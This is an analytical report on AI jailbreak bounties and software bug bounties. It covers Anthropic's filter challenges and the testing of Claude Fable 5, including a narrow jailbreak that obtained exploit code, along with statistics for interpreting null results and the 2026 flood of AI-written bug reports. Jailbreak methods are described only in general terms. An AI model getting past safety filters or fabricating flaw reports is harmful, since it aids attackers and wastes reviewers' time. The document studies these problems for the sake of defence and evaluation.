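The grader adds a small uncertainty because it refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% for one question. Most entrants submitted again, and Anthropic estimates that regrading would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions. The refusals probably made little difference to the final count, but with only four successes, a single error could matter.

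In Anthropic's February demonstration, nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants or teams did so in the last two. Anthropic had announced the prizes on the third day, so the money may have helped, but a more likely reason is that the task had stages. All 339 entrants passed the first question, and people needed time to learn how the filters behaved before they could pass the rest. A bounty that pays only for a complete universal jailbreak may therefore get few successful submissions at the start, when a typical software bounty gets the most. If Anthropic had ended the demonstration after five days, it would have recorded no successes, and we can't know how many more entrants would have succeeded in a second week.

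The hourly pay also looks low. Spread over all the hours people worked, $55,000 comes to about $15 an hour, and most entrants earned nothing. In 2024 people worked for more than 3,000 hours, an average of at least 16 each, and nobody claimed the main reward.

Later testing showed that the February winners hadn't found all the weaknesses in the first generation of filters. Anthropic found that these filters were still vulnerable to two broad classes of attack, and redesigned the system so that one filter could examine a question and its answer together. In tests with people, this change cut successful attempts by more than half. The fourth row of the table shows the later result for the full system.

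Running the same attacks on each version gives a fairer comparison. Anthropic did this with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts, which succeeded 86% of the time on a model without the filters and 4.4% of the time with them. However, a fixed set of attacks can only test for tricks that somebody already knows. Open campaigns are meant to find the others, but their results are harder to compare between versions.

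### What AI bounties have paid out

Press reports give a longer series of running totals for OpenAI's security bounty, though these count ordinary bugs and not jailbreaks. One day after the April 2023 launch, Fortune (2023) counted 14 flaws, with an average payment of $1,287.50. By mid-June the total was 50, the average payment was about $786, and more than 4,500 researchers had signed up, according to The Record's *ChatGPT’s maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs*. The total was 209 in March 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*, and 409 in March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*.

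| Period | New flaws accepted or rewarded | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| First day | 14 | |
| Rest of the time to mid-June 2023 | 36 | about 17 |
| Mid-June 2023 to March 2025 | 159 | about 7 |
| March 2025 to March 2026 | 200 | about 17 |

For almost two years the programme behaved much like the HackerOne programmes that Maillart and colleagues studied. If we fit their curve to data from the first nine weeks, it predicts about 240 flaws by March 2025, not far above the actual 209. It predicts only about 70 more in the following year, but researchers found nearly three times that many.

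OpenAI had raised its maximum reward to $100,000 at the start of that year, which may have drawn in new people, but few of them can have earned close to that. Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* gives an average payment of $590.95 for the three months to late March 2026, which is lower than in June 2023. Parameter Labs received only $5,000 for a serious flaw that exposed users' private chats, Punto Informatico reports. OpenAI also added products during the year, and researchers had better AI tools, so the higher maximum doesn't deserve all the credit.

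The safety bounty has paid for far fewer flaws. Quinn reports that it had rewarded two, at an average of $500, a few days after its public launch in March 2026. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* puts the total at six a few months later, with a recent average of $250, the lowest amount OpenAI pays. It suggests the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust. But too few people may know about the programme, or OpenAI may be strict about what it accepts, and the totals don't show which explanation is right. Researchers may also be sending reports that fit either programme to the better-paid security bounty.

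Anthropic doesn't seem to have published a comparable total for its public software bounty, so outsiders can't tell whether the number of reports is rising or falling.

### How a new model resets the count

New products can make an old programme busy again even if its rewards stay the same. OpenAI's planned bonus pools for newly launched features will probably add to the jump in reports after each launch. It would then be hard to tell from the total number of reports whether a programme still finds old flaws or only new ones.

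A new AI model may not fully reset the count of weaknesses, because it may inherit some from the previous model. Suppose the old model had 100 weaknesses, researchers had found 60, and the developer had closed 50 of those. If the rest carry over and the new model adds 30 of its own, it starts with 80 weaknesses. Of these, 30 are new, 40 are old ones that nobody has found, and 10 are old ones that researchers already know about. Researchers could report those 10 within hours by retrying what had worked before. Their reports would make the new model look easy to break, but would be little evidence of how well anyone had searched it.

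The developer could separate old weaknesses from new ones by testing each jailbreak on both the old and the new model, much as Ozment and Schechter separated flaws in old code from flaws in new code. A technique that works on both models has exposed an old weakness, while one that works only on the new model has probably exposed a new one. If most successful techniques on a new model also worked on the last one, the developer would have reason to keep paying people to search the old model after its replacement appears. OpenAI had a good opportunity to make this comparison in July 2026, when its biology bounty briefly covered both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

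## What it means when a programme finds nothing

A bounty may pay nobody because the system is hard to break or because the search was weak. The number of hours people spent searching can help distinguish these explanations, but only under strong assumptions.

If researchers find flaws at a steady rate, the chance of finding none is:

chance of no finds = e^(−rate × hours)

Researchers usually interpret a null result by calculating the highest rate of finds that would still leave a 5% chance of finding nothing. This is the rate at which rate × hours is about 3. No finds in 1,000 hours is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to three finds per 1,000 hours, or about one every 333 hours. At that rate, an attacker who paid testers $100 an hour could expect to spend about $33,000 on a jailbreak. To rule out more than one find per 10,000 hours, researchers would have to search for 30,000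 hours and find nothing.

Only hours spent searching for new problems count towards the limit. If people spent 800 of the 1,000 hours waiting for replies or retyping well-known prompts, the remaining 200 hours support only a weaker limit of one find per 67 hours. Attention also tends to fade when there is little to find, so later hours may count for less than earlier ones.

The formula also treats every hour as equally likely to succeed, whoever is searching. Suppose 100 people search for ten hours each. Ninety are novices who would find a flaw once every 10,000 hours, and ten are experts who would find one every 200. The whole group would have a 55% chance of finding nothing. But if five of those experts then worked full time for a week, they would have a 63% chance of finding a flaw.

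Some jailbreaks also take a long time to build. If one needs 50 hours of preparation, 100 people who each give up after ten hours will never find it, but a single persistent team might. The assumption of a steady rate fails altogether when new methods appear. An AI model found the old flaw in FFmpeg after other tools had missed it, and another million runs of those tools would have added almost nothing.

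### Planting flaws to measure the search

A developer can measure the quality of a search by planting known flaws in the system and counting how many the testers find. If the testers find six out of ten, they have about a 40% chance of missing a real flaw of similar difficulty.

This gives a null result a clearer meaning. Suppose the developer thought beforehand that there was a 50% chance of one such flaw. If the testers find six of the ten planted flaws and no real one, the chance that the real flaw exists falls to 29%:

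0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) = 0.29

If they had found nine planted flaws, it would fall to 9%. If they had found only one, it would still be 47%, and the developer would have learned almost nothing from the search.

Ten planted flaws are too few to measure a detection rate precisely. If reviewers find six of them, the result is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 26% to 88%, so the chance of missing a real flaw could be anywhere from 12% to 74%.

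The planted flaws also have to be about as hard to find as the real ones. Gersbach and colleagues favour easy flaws for motivating testers, but finding an easy flaw shows only that someone took part. To measure how well testers search, a developer needs flaws of varied difficulty. It could use a separate copy of the system to reintroduce weaknesses it has already repaired, whose difficulty it may be able to judge from how long the original finders took. Testers who remember the old techniques would have an unfair advantage, though, and no set of old flaws can measure how well people would find a new kind.

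The mammogram study by Evans and colleagues applied the same method to radiologists, with known cancers as the planted flaws.

### Comparing what two teams find

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. A developer can do much the same with two teams that search independently. Suppose the first team finds 20 flaws and the second finds 15, with five in common. The second team found a quarter of the first team's flaws, so its own 15 are probably about a quarter of the total:

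total flaws = 20 × 15 / 5 = 60

The teams have found 30 different flaws between them, so about 30 remain. Five shared flaws are too few for a precise estimate. A common correction for small samples lowers the estimated total from 60 to 55, with a rough 95% range of 30 to 83. At the low end of that range, the teams would have found every flaw.

Estimating the total number of flaws from the overlap between two teams' findings gives too low a figure when some flaws are much easier to find than others. Suppose a system has ten easy flaws that both teams always find, and 50 hard ones that each team has a 10% chance of finding. Each team finds about 15 flaws, and on average about 10.5 of them are the same. The formula then gives a total of about 21, when there are 60. Teams that trained together or search with the same AI model will also find too many of the same flaws, which makes the system look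 safer than it is.

Comparing the finds of teams with different specialities overestimates the number of flaws left, because such teams find few of the same flaws however thoroughly they search. A comparison of Chromium's staff with its outside researchers, for example, would probably produce this error.

The browser data of Atefi and colleagues allow a check of the idea on real software. By 2021 reports had fallen, which suggested that Firefox had few flaws left, but different people rarely found the same flaw, which suggested that many remained. Mozilla's results with AI in 2026 fit better with many remaining. The check is rough because much of the code had changed by then, and because fixing a flaw ended the chance that someone else would find it.

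For jailbreaks, the estimate also depends on how the developer groups similar prompts. If the developer counted ten of the finds in the first example as shared instead of five, the estimated number remaining would fall from 30 to five. If neither team finds anything, there is no overlap to measure, so the developer would have to compare partial successes or go back to planted flaws.

### The tests of Claude Fable 5

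In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with new filters to stop people from using it for cyberattacks. In its launch announcement, Anthropic reported that an outside bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. The details in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) make this result weaker evidence about Fable 5 than the limit of one find per 333 hours in the example above would suggest.

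Most of the hours came from a public contest that Anthropic ran with Gray Swan. Entrants attacked an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, protected by filters very similar to those of Fable 5. They made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic believes took "on the order of 1,000 hours". That estimate implies an average of about 36 seconds per attempt, and an average of 18 seconds would halve the total.

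The entrants did find two jailbreaks that each worked on a single task. Both tasks were among the simpler ones and had defensive as well as offensive uses. Two finds in 1,000 hours is a rate of one every 500 hours, with a 95% range from one every 140 hours to one every 4,100 hours.

A private contest targeted Fable 5 itself and received 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded. If each took as long as an attempt in the public contest, testers spent only about 20 hours in total, which would only rule out successes more frequent than about one every seven hours. Invited testers may well have spent much longer on each submission. Because the task was so hard, Anthropic continued the private contest as hourly paid work to keep the testers engaged.

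Anthropic lists several other limits. Entrants couldn't use the programming interface, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they couldn't rewind a conversation after the filters blocked it. Anthropic's own automated attacker, which could rewind, completed 5% of a set of short tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards.

Specialists made more progress than the crowd. Within a few hours, testers at the UK AI Security Institute had a jailbreak that worked on single questions about cyberattacks. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but they couldn't reliably get it to complete a whole one. The institute cautioned that these times don't measure how robust the filters are compared with other filters, because it had to adapt its methods to long tasks.

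Another tester, Trajectory Labs, spent five days adapting an earlier jailbreak to the launch version of the filters on Opus 4.8, and used it to exploit a flaw in Firefox. It also spent about five days looking for a universal jailbreak and didn't find one. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours on one ransomware task without success.

Anthropic expected the filters to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". Five days around the clock would be 120 hours, so Anthropic doesn't seem to have taken the null result as a guarantee that the filters would hold for 333 hours.

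According to Quartz, Anthropic also said that the US government, the UK institute and other organisations had spent thousands of hours testing the models without finding a universal jailbreak. If 3,000 hours went into the same search, the limit would tighten to one find per 1,000 hours. But testers used different methods, and many of them attacked Opus 4.8, so adding up their hours this way would be misleading.

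### Nineteen days offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. Amazon researchers then found a way past its safeguards that led the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon called administration officials on the evening of June 11, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

The next day the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the following day, 19 days after the order (Miami Herald, 2026).

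Anthropic responded on June 12 that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gave a fuller account and called the jailbreak minor. The company's filters deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and Anthropic believes Amazon's technique got some of those requests through but not the dangerous ones. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. On Anthropic's later severity scale, a jailbreak with no capability gain rates CJS-0.

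Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. About 100 security professionals signed a letter against the controls, according to Kahn (2026) in Fortune. They argued that other models could do similar work and that defenders needed it.

Officials took the finding much more seriously. Sources told Axios the report showed access to parts of the Mythos model that threatened national security. One official said the administration didn't regard other companies' models as threats because they fell short of Mythos. Another source accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said it should have fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated.

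Some of this dispute is about what a narrow jailbreak implies. Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the material Amazon obtained was not especially dangerous, and anyone with access to the other models and the report could repeat the comparison. It is weaker evidence about what else the technique might have unlocked, because the published comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report. To find out, testers would also have to try the technique on flaws that only a model as capable as Mythos can find.

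Kahn reports that Moussouris had argued nobody could meaningfully fix the problem without making the model less useful to defenders. To repair it, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

### Why both results can be true

The bounty and Amazon's report described different targets and different kinds of success.

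| | Public bounty | Amazon's report |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Opus 4.8 with similar filters | Fable 5 |
| Tasks | A set list of attacks, such as exploiting flaws and creating ransomware | Identifying flaws in software, with one demonstration of an exploit |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | None |
| Narrower jailbreaks | Two | One |

A system can resist universal jailbreaks and still have many narrow ones. Participants in the bounty had already found two narrow jailbreaks, so a third was not surprising. Even if finding one took 500 hours on average in the contest, a model open to the public would probably face that many hours of attack very quickly.

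The bounty had not systematically tested how the filters separated ordinary defensive work from attacks. Entrants worked through a list of offensive tasks, so they had no reason to map which borderline requests got through. ALICE, one of the outside testers in the System Card, couldn't complete any of the set tasks, but it did find that the filters blocked borderline requests inconsistently. That finding was probably a better warning of the later trouble than the absence of a universal jailbreak.

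Anthropic could report that nobody had found the worst kind of jailbreak, but three days after the launch officials had no agreed scale for judging how serious a narrower one was.

### What to publish beside a null result

Anthropic disclosed more about these tests than the 1,000 hours spent on them, but readers had to go to the System Card for the details. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* repeated the hours and attempts without mentioning that the public entrants had attacked Opus 4.8. A developer should put the main test conditions in the same paragraph as the result.

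| What to publish | What the System Card gives for the public bounty |
|---|---|
| Hours, and how the developer measured them | About 1,000, estimated from the number of attempts |
| Number and skill of testers | Not given |
| Access | Model, filters, tools and the main restrictions |
| Reward | Not given |
| Scope and the definition of success | Types of task and a general definition |
| Rejected reports, with reasons | Not given |

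The number of testers matters less than how the hours were spread among them. A developer could publish the total hours worked by the ten most active testers and how many of them had broken a comparable system before. Readers could then distinguish a long search by experts from 1,000 people trying for an hour each. The size of the reward also matters, because an unclaimed $50,000 prize is much better evidence that a system is hard to break than an unclaimed $500 one.

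A programme can report a null result even when testers found jailbreaks that fell short of its definition of success. In the Fable 5 tests, a universal jailbreak had to unlock most or all of the cyber tasks, so a technique that unlocked a third of them would not have counted. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic said that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. That result is easier to compare with others if developers adopt the same scale, but it would still be true if testers had found several jailbreaks one level down. Developers should report the number of jailbreaks found at each level.

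Rejected reports are the hardest of these to judge from outside. While Fable 5 was offline, 0DIN, which runs its own bounty for AI flaws, said it already had 11 jailbreaks. 0DIN has a commercial interest in the subject, and the count alone doesn't show whether any of the jailbreaks was dangerous. Kovacs of SecurityWeek describes another public claim that Anthropic rejected. Anthropic concluded that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources.

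Those are sensible grounds for rejection, but outsiders need to know how often a developer uses each one. Ten reports rejected only because the answers lacked detail would be more worrying than ten rejected because the prompts were copied from social media. Developers can publish the number of reports rejected for each reason without revealing any prompts.

Companies should also set the target, the length of the campaign and the grading rules before it starts, and report every campaign they run. Otherwise a company could stop a campaign just before someone succeeds, or run five and announce only the two that found nothing.

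## Whether a flood of AI-written reports weakens human review

Several software bounties received more reports in 2026 than their staff could handle. An AI model can write a convincing bug report in about a minute, but people may need hours to check whether the flaw is real. According to the website CoClaw, curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimated in July 2025 that three or four people review each report the project receives, and that each spends between 30 minutes and three hours on it. By that estimate, one report can take up to 12 hours of work.

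### Who pays for a bad report

Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics*, separate the cost of generating reports from the cost of checking them. In simplified form:

cost per confirmed flaw = (cost of generating a report + cost of checking it) / share of reports that are real

They quote prices for Claude Opus 4.6 of $5 per million tokens (short pieces of text) read and $25 per million written. If a model reads 200,000 tokens of code and writes 10,000 for each report, the report costs $1.25 to produce. If checking it takes two hours at $100 an hour, that adds $200. Each confirmed flaw then costs about $1,340 if 15% of the reports are real, and $4,025 if only 5% are, with $4,000 of that going to checking.

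A company that uses AI to search its own code pays both to generate each report and to check it. In a bounty program, the researcher pays the $1.25 to generate a report and the developer pays the $200 to check it. With a $500 bounty, someone who submits unchecked AI output makes a profit if more than one report in 400 is real. At that rate, the developer would spend $80,000 on checking for every real flaw.

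Writing a plausible report used to take a lot of work. If it took four hours, someone who valued their time at $50 an hour needed a 40% chance of winning a $500 bounty to break even. This effort kept out many bad reports without any rule against them.

### The closures and pauses of 2026

Curl stopped paying for reports of flaws at the end of January 2026. Its bounty had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws since 2019, but Stenberg said the share of reports that were real fell from above 15% to below 5% in 2025. He wanted to remove the incentive to make up flaws. He also complained that human-written reports had got worse, and that many reporters would rather argue about severity than help with a fix. Joshua Rogers, a bug hunter known for using AI, supported the decision, according to etn.se's *cURL removes bug bounties*.

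The flood of reports was worse at curl than at most projects. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby and Rails, and found that the number of reports they received had stayed flat or fallen slightly over the previous year. Stenberg doesn't know why curl attracted so many more.

The Internet Bug Bounty, which had funded curl's rewards, paused new submissions in March because open-source projects were receiving too many reports of real flaws. HackerOne said that AI-assisted research had changed the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. Software companies had funded the programme since 2012, with 80% of payouts going to people who found flaws and the rest supporting repairs. Node.js, a widely used system for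 running JavaScript, also paused its bounty because it had lost its funding (Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*).

On October 1 Google stopped accepting reports of flaws in its open-source products, blaming a rise in automated submissions, most of them invalid (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). The pause covers only part of one programme. Google still accepts reports about its software supply chain (how it builds and delivers the code) and plans an update in early 2027.

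Google had already tried a milder remedy in March, when it began to require stronger proof for some reports and dropped rewards for some minor flaws, according to *Google praised AI for finding bugs* (Keverenge, 2026). CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) describes this as a ban on AI-written reports, but in the passage it quotes, Google asks only for better proof. The rule didn't reduce the flood of reports enough for Google to keep the programme open for the rest of the year.

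Intel suspended its bounty too, but gave no reason, so its decision isn't evidence about AI.

These programmes faced different problems. Invalid reports use up the time of the people who check them. Valid duplicates reduce what researchers can expect to earn. When anyone can find a flaw with little effort, developers have less reason to pay well for it.

### Invalid reports and the people who check them

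In Help Net Security's *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (2026), Kara Sprague says that submissions to bug bounty platforms have grown to 2.8 times their January 2025 level, and valid reports to 1.9 times. The valid share has therefore fallen by about a third, but developers are receiving nearly twice as many reports of real flaws. Sprague can't say how much of either increase comes from AI, because many good reports now involve it as well.

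A growing share of reports is waiting for more information or a decision. This delay could do more lasting damage than the extra work, since slow replies were already among hunters' worst complaints. Triage staff may also become too ready to reject reports when most of those they see are worthless. The experiments on rare targets suggest this, though none of them involved bug reports.

Curl's experience after January helps test whether the rewards were causing the problem. Reports fell sharply in February, but curl had moved from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time, so some reporters may not have known where to send them. Curl returned to HackerOne on March 1, still without rewards. Reports then rose to more than one a day, twice the 2025 rate, and Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) describes them as much better. According to daily.dev's summary of it, about 15% to 16% of the reports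 were real, and nearly all showed signs of AI assistance.

Ending curl's bounty may have improved the reports, because people no longer had a financial reason to submit nonsense. HackerOne's clients, many of whom still pay bounties, saw the share of valid reports fall over a longer period. But AI models also improved that winter. Stenberg informally polled other maintainers and heard that reports had improved in the same way at dozens of projects, including Firefox, which has a bounty. Curl's 2025 figures were unusually bad, so some recovery was likely anyway.

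Better reports haven't reduced the work of reviewing them. At the 2025 rate of about 180 reports a year, a 5% success rate gives curl nine real flaws and 171 other reports. At 365 reports a year and a 15% success rate, it gets about 55 real flaws and 310 other reports. The number of unconfirmed reports has therefore grown by about 80%, even though Stenberg no longer regards junk as a problem. He now spends most of his days on security reports and worries about his colleagues' health as well as his own.

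Real flaws take time too, because someone has to fix them, trace when they first appeared and explain them to the public. All the real flaws found in curl in the last few years were of low or medium severity. A small team may find many minor but real flaws harder to handle than obvious nonsense, because nobody feels able to ignore them.

### Duplicates and shorter deadlines

Google now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, and the average report is three times as long, according to its *Expanding Transparency*. Duplicates' share of all reports has presumably grown less than 15-fold, because total reports have also increased. If the total had tripled, for example, the share would be five times as large.

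In April, security researcher Himanshu Anand reported a flaw that let anyone buy goods from an online shop without paying. He was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. Even an unpaid duplicate is useful to the developer, because if 11 honest people have found a flaw, criminals have probably found it too, and the repair is urgent.

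AI tools can leave researchers worse off even when they work well. In the earlier example, a researcher's expected pay was about $44 an hour for a 40-hour search. A tool that cut the search to ten hours would raise this to $175 an hour if nobody else had it. If everyone had it and the researcher's chance of being first to report the bug fell from 50% to 10%, expected pay would be only $35 an hour. Competition to be first also rewards people who submit reports before checking them, so it could produce more invalid reports.

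In November 2026, Anthropic said it would shorten the time it gives owners of other software to fix a flaw it has found before it publishes the details. It had allowed 90 days, assuming that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw in that time. One reason for the change is that Anthropic no longer believes this. It says that when one model can find a flaw, another model is increasingly likely to find it too, and it reports seeing more rediscovery as models improve (ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*). From January 2027 it will allow 30 days for high-severity and critical flaws and 45 for the rest, according to Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*.

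Project Zero, Google's team for finding serious flaws, made a similar decision three days earlier. It will cut its 90-day disclosure deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Silvanovich (2026) writes in *Policy and Disclosure* that the team's members now find several flaws a week in software where they once found a few a year. Unlike Anthropic, Project Zero sets one deadline for all flaws, arguing that a flaw's severity doesn't affect how likely an attacker is to find it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*.

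Both policies cover flaws that the companies find in other people's software, so they don't change the terms of any bounty. But if two companies with so much experience of AI-assisted searching expect others to find the same flaws within weeks, bounty hunters who use similar models should expect more duplicate reports.

Shorter deadlines don't give anyone more time to make repairs. By early November Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of repairs for 629, or about 12%. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, warned that maintainers will eventually burn out and give up. Anthropic promises to suggest a repair where it can, and to agree on a manageable pace before it sends a project many reports. Bounty hunters can't easily make the same promises because they compete to be first.

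### The falling price of easy flaws

Sprague expects rewards for routine, medium-severity flaws to fall, because programmes have less reason to pay people to find what automated tools can find. Google has already acted on this reasoning. According to SecurityWeek, it cut some Chrome rewards to a tenth of what they were, but it still pays up to $250,000 for an attack that combines flaws to get through all of the browser's defences. It raised the top reward for Android to $1.5 million.

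Google says it changed the programs because AI has made it much easier to identify the cause of a flaw, suggest a repair and find variants, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. It wants reports with concrete proof, a feasible attack and ideally a repair. It also wants people to work on complex flaws that still need human expertise, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026). Google expects to pay out more in 2026 than the record $17.1 million it paid in 2025, so the changes aren't meant to save money overall.

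Google can also search its own code. Keverenge reports that one of its AI agents has found more than 500 flaws of a common type in its web applications. If an internal tool can find and confirm such a flaw for $300, a developer has little reason to pay an outsider $3,000 for it, unless attackers are likely to find it before the tool does, an exception Sprague also makes. Cheaper searching helps attackers too, so leaving a medium-severity flaw in place may have become riskier.

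By contrast, OpenAI raised its rewards for both medium and severe flaws in November 2026, so companies evidently disagree about what a medium flaw is now worth.

Lower rewards for easy flaws could also reduce the supply of experts. Newcomers produced much of the gain after Google's 2024 reward increase, and many presumably learned on simpler flaws first. If those pay almost nothing, fewer people may stay long enough to become good at finding the difficult ones. Google hopes to help people learn by automatically publishing reports that earn $10,000 or more, starting with those submitted in December 2026. These reports will show researchers what a valuable report looks like, but publishing them won't provide income while researchers practise.

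### Rules that make reporting harder

Bounty platforms and individual programmes have responded by making it harder to submit a report. Oyama and colleagues list most of the rules below. Ng reports the Firedancer fee and HackerOne's identity checks in *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports*.

| Rule | Example | What it costs an honest researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Working demonstration | GitHub has required one since May 2026 | Extra work on every report |
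| Refundable deposit | Cantina keeps it for spam and careless AI reports | Money at risk |
| Fee | Firedancer has required one unit of the cryptocurrency SOL per report since October 2026 | The fee, even for a valid duplicate |
| Submission cap | Immunefi allows newcomers one report a day until their first payment | Delay |
| Track record | Node.js blocks newcomers with no record on HackerOne | No way in for some beginners |
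| Identity check | HackerOne introduced one in the third quarter of 2026 | Privacy |

Not all of these rules are a response to AI. Sherlock, another platform, has withheld payment since July 2023 from researchers with too few valid reports.

A deposit works well if the platform can tell carelessness from an honest mistake. Suppose an unchecked AI-written report costs $1.25 to produce and has a 1% chance of earning $500, for an average profit of $3.75. A $20 deposit that the platform keeps after a rejection turns this into an average loss of about $16. A careful researcher gets the deposit back even when a report is wrong. Firedancer's fee is harsher because the researcher never gets the token back. A researcher for whom nine in ten valid reports are duplicates would lose ten tokens for every bounty.

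Stenberg considered charging reporters and decided against it. International payments and refunds would have meant more administration, and a fee would have kept out some people with real findings.

A researcher who has to supply a working demonstration does more of the checking, and a computer can often run the demonstration automatically. But some real flaws are hard to demonstrate legally. GitGuardian, a security company, reported leaked private keys, but the reports were closed without payment because the reviewers wanted proof that the keys could be exploited. Getting that proof would have meant breaking into the system, according to Oyama and colleagues.

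### A model in which researchers leave and attackers stay

All these rules make reporting harder, but someone who plans to attack a system doesn't have to file a report. Oyama and colleagues added this difference to the model in which researchers and attackers race to find the same severe flaw.

In their version, a researcher joins a programme only if the expected gain from searching covers the participation cost, f. More researchers mean a smaller chance of winning for each, so people keep joining until the last one just breaks even. When a platform raises f, some leave. Those who remain have fewer rivals and search harder. In equilibrium, each one's effort is:

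effort = √(2f / c)

As before, c sets how costly effort is for researchers. The developer pays for damage from attacks, for bounties and for triage. Oyama and colleagues assume that the triage bill rises in proportion to the researchers' combined effort:

triage bill = triage burden × number of researchers × effort of each

In the main example, the bounty stays fixed and the participation cost rises by about a third. The units are arbitrary, and the damage and bounty figures below follow from the model's equations.

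| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Participation cost | 0.1285 | 0.175 |
| Expert researchers | 25.8 | 8.8 |
| Effort of each | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Combined effort | 9.3 | 3.7 |
| Each one's chance of being first to a severe flaw | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| Expected damage from attacks | 8.6 | 12.2 |
| Expected bounties | 4.5 | 2.1 |

Each remaining researcher works harder and wins more often, but too few remain to make up for those who left. Researchers' combined chance of being the first to reach a severe flaw falls from about 44% to 20%. A platform would have to count the valid severe reports each developer receives to see this loss, because the success of its active members alone would suggest that the rules were working.

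Excluding triage, the rules raise the developer's costs by 1.18, because the extra damage outweighs the savings on bounties. They also reduce combined effort by about 5.58 units, which saves the developer 5.58 times the triage burden. The developer therefore breaks even at a burden of about 0.211 (1.18 / 5.58). It loses 0.62 overall at a burden of 0.1 and gains 1.05 at 0.4.

The triage burden at which the rules become worthwhile rises with how much the developer has to lose. This threshold is 0.118 if a successful attack costs 10 units, 0.211 at 30 units and 0.849 at 100. At the highest stakes, however, the existing bounty can no longer attract anyone once the rules are in force, and the programme collapses.

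### Why changing the bounty changes the answer

At the model's base settings, a developer that resets its bounty after the rule change never gains from the rules. If it wants fewer researchers, it can lower the bounty, which reduces reports and saves money. A higher participation cost only makes it more expensive to attract however many researchers it wants.

With a triage burden of 0.2, the developer's best response to the new rules is to raise the bounty from 17.3 to 19.7. The number of researchers still falls from 15.0 to 6.3, and total costs rise from 14.56 to 14.99. The higher bounty keeps the programme from collapsing but doesn't recover what the developer lost. The rules can still help in one case, when joining takes so little effort that people would do it even for a bounty of zero, because the developer then can't reduce the crowd any further by cutting the bounty.

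Curl looks a lot like that case, since it cut its bounty to zero and soon received twice as many reports as the year before. Oyama and colleagues acknowledge the general problem, because the flood came from new AI tools and not from a change in rewards. A developer in curl's position can't rely on the bounty to control the number of reports, so submission limits may be more useful than the model implies.

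The model's most important omission is spam. It assumes every researcher is an expert, so it doesn't count the benefit of a rule that keeps out low-quality reports. It also assumes every report takes the same effort to check, although a reviewer can often dismiss obvious nonsense quickly. These assumptions make the rules look worse than they probably are.

The numbers are illustrative too, since Oyama and colleagues chose them to match examples in the earlier race model, not from records of real programmes. A positive threshold appeared in all 14 sets of numbers they tried, but its value varied widely. In the base settings, attackers also win most of the races. When they lowered the attackers' share to between 5% and 50%, the threshold fell to between 0.03 and 0.20, so the rules would help a developer with a lighter triage burden.

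Developers can use a simpler test from the same paper. A rule has helped if:

savings on triage and bounties > cost of one attack × drop in valid severe reports

The test assumes the worst case, in which attackers find every flaw that researchers no longer report. Suppose a rule saves $400,000 a year and valid severe reports fall by three. If each attack would cause $100,000 of damage, the rule adds at most $300,000 of damage, which is less than it saves. If each attack would cause $1 million of damage, the rule could add up to $3 million, so the test is inconclusive.

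### AI in skilled hands

Good researchers use AI too, which is a reason not to see it mainly as a source of junk reports. Before curl ended its bounty, Stenberg already knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes, according to an article quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. By spring, nearly all reports, good and bad, were AI-assisted, so a rule against AI would have excluded most reports of real flaws.

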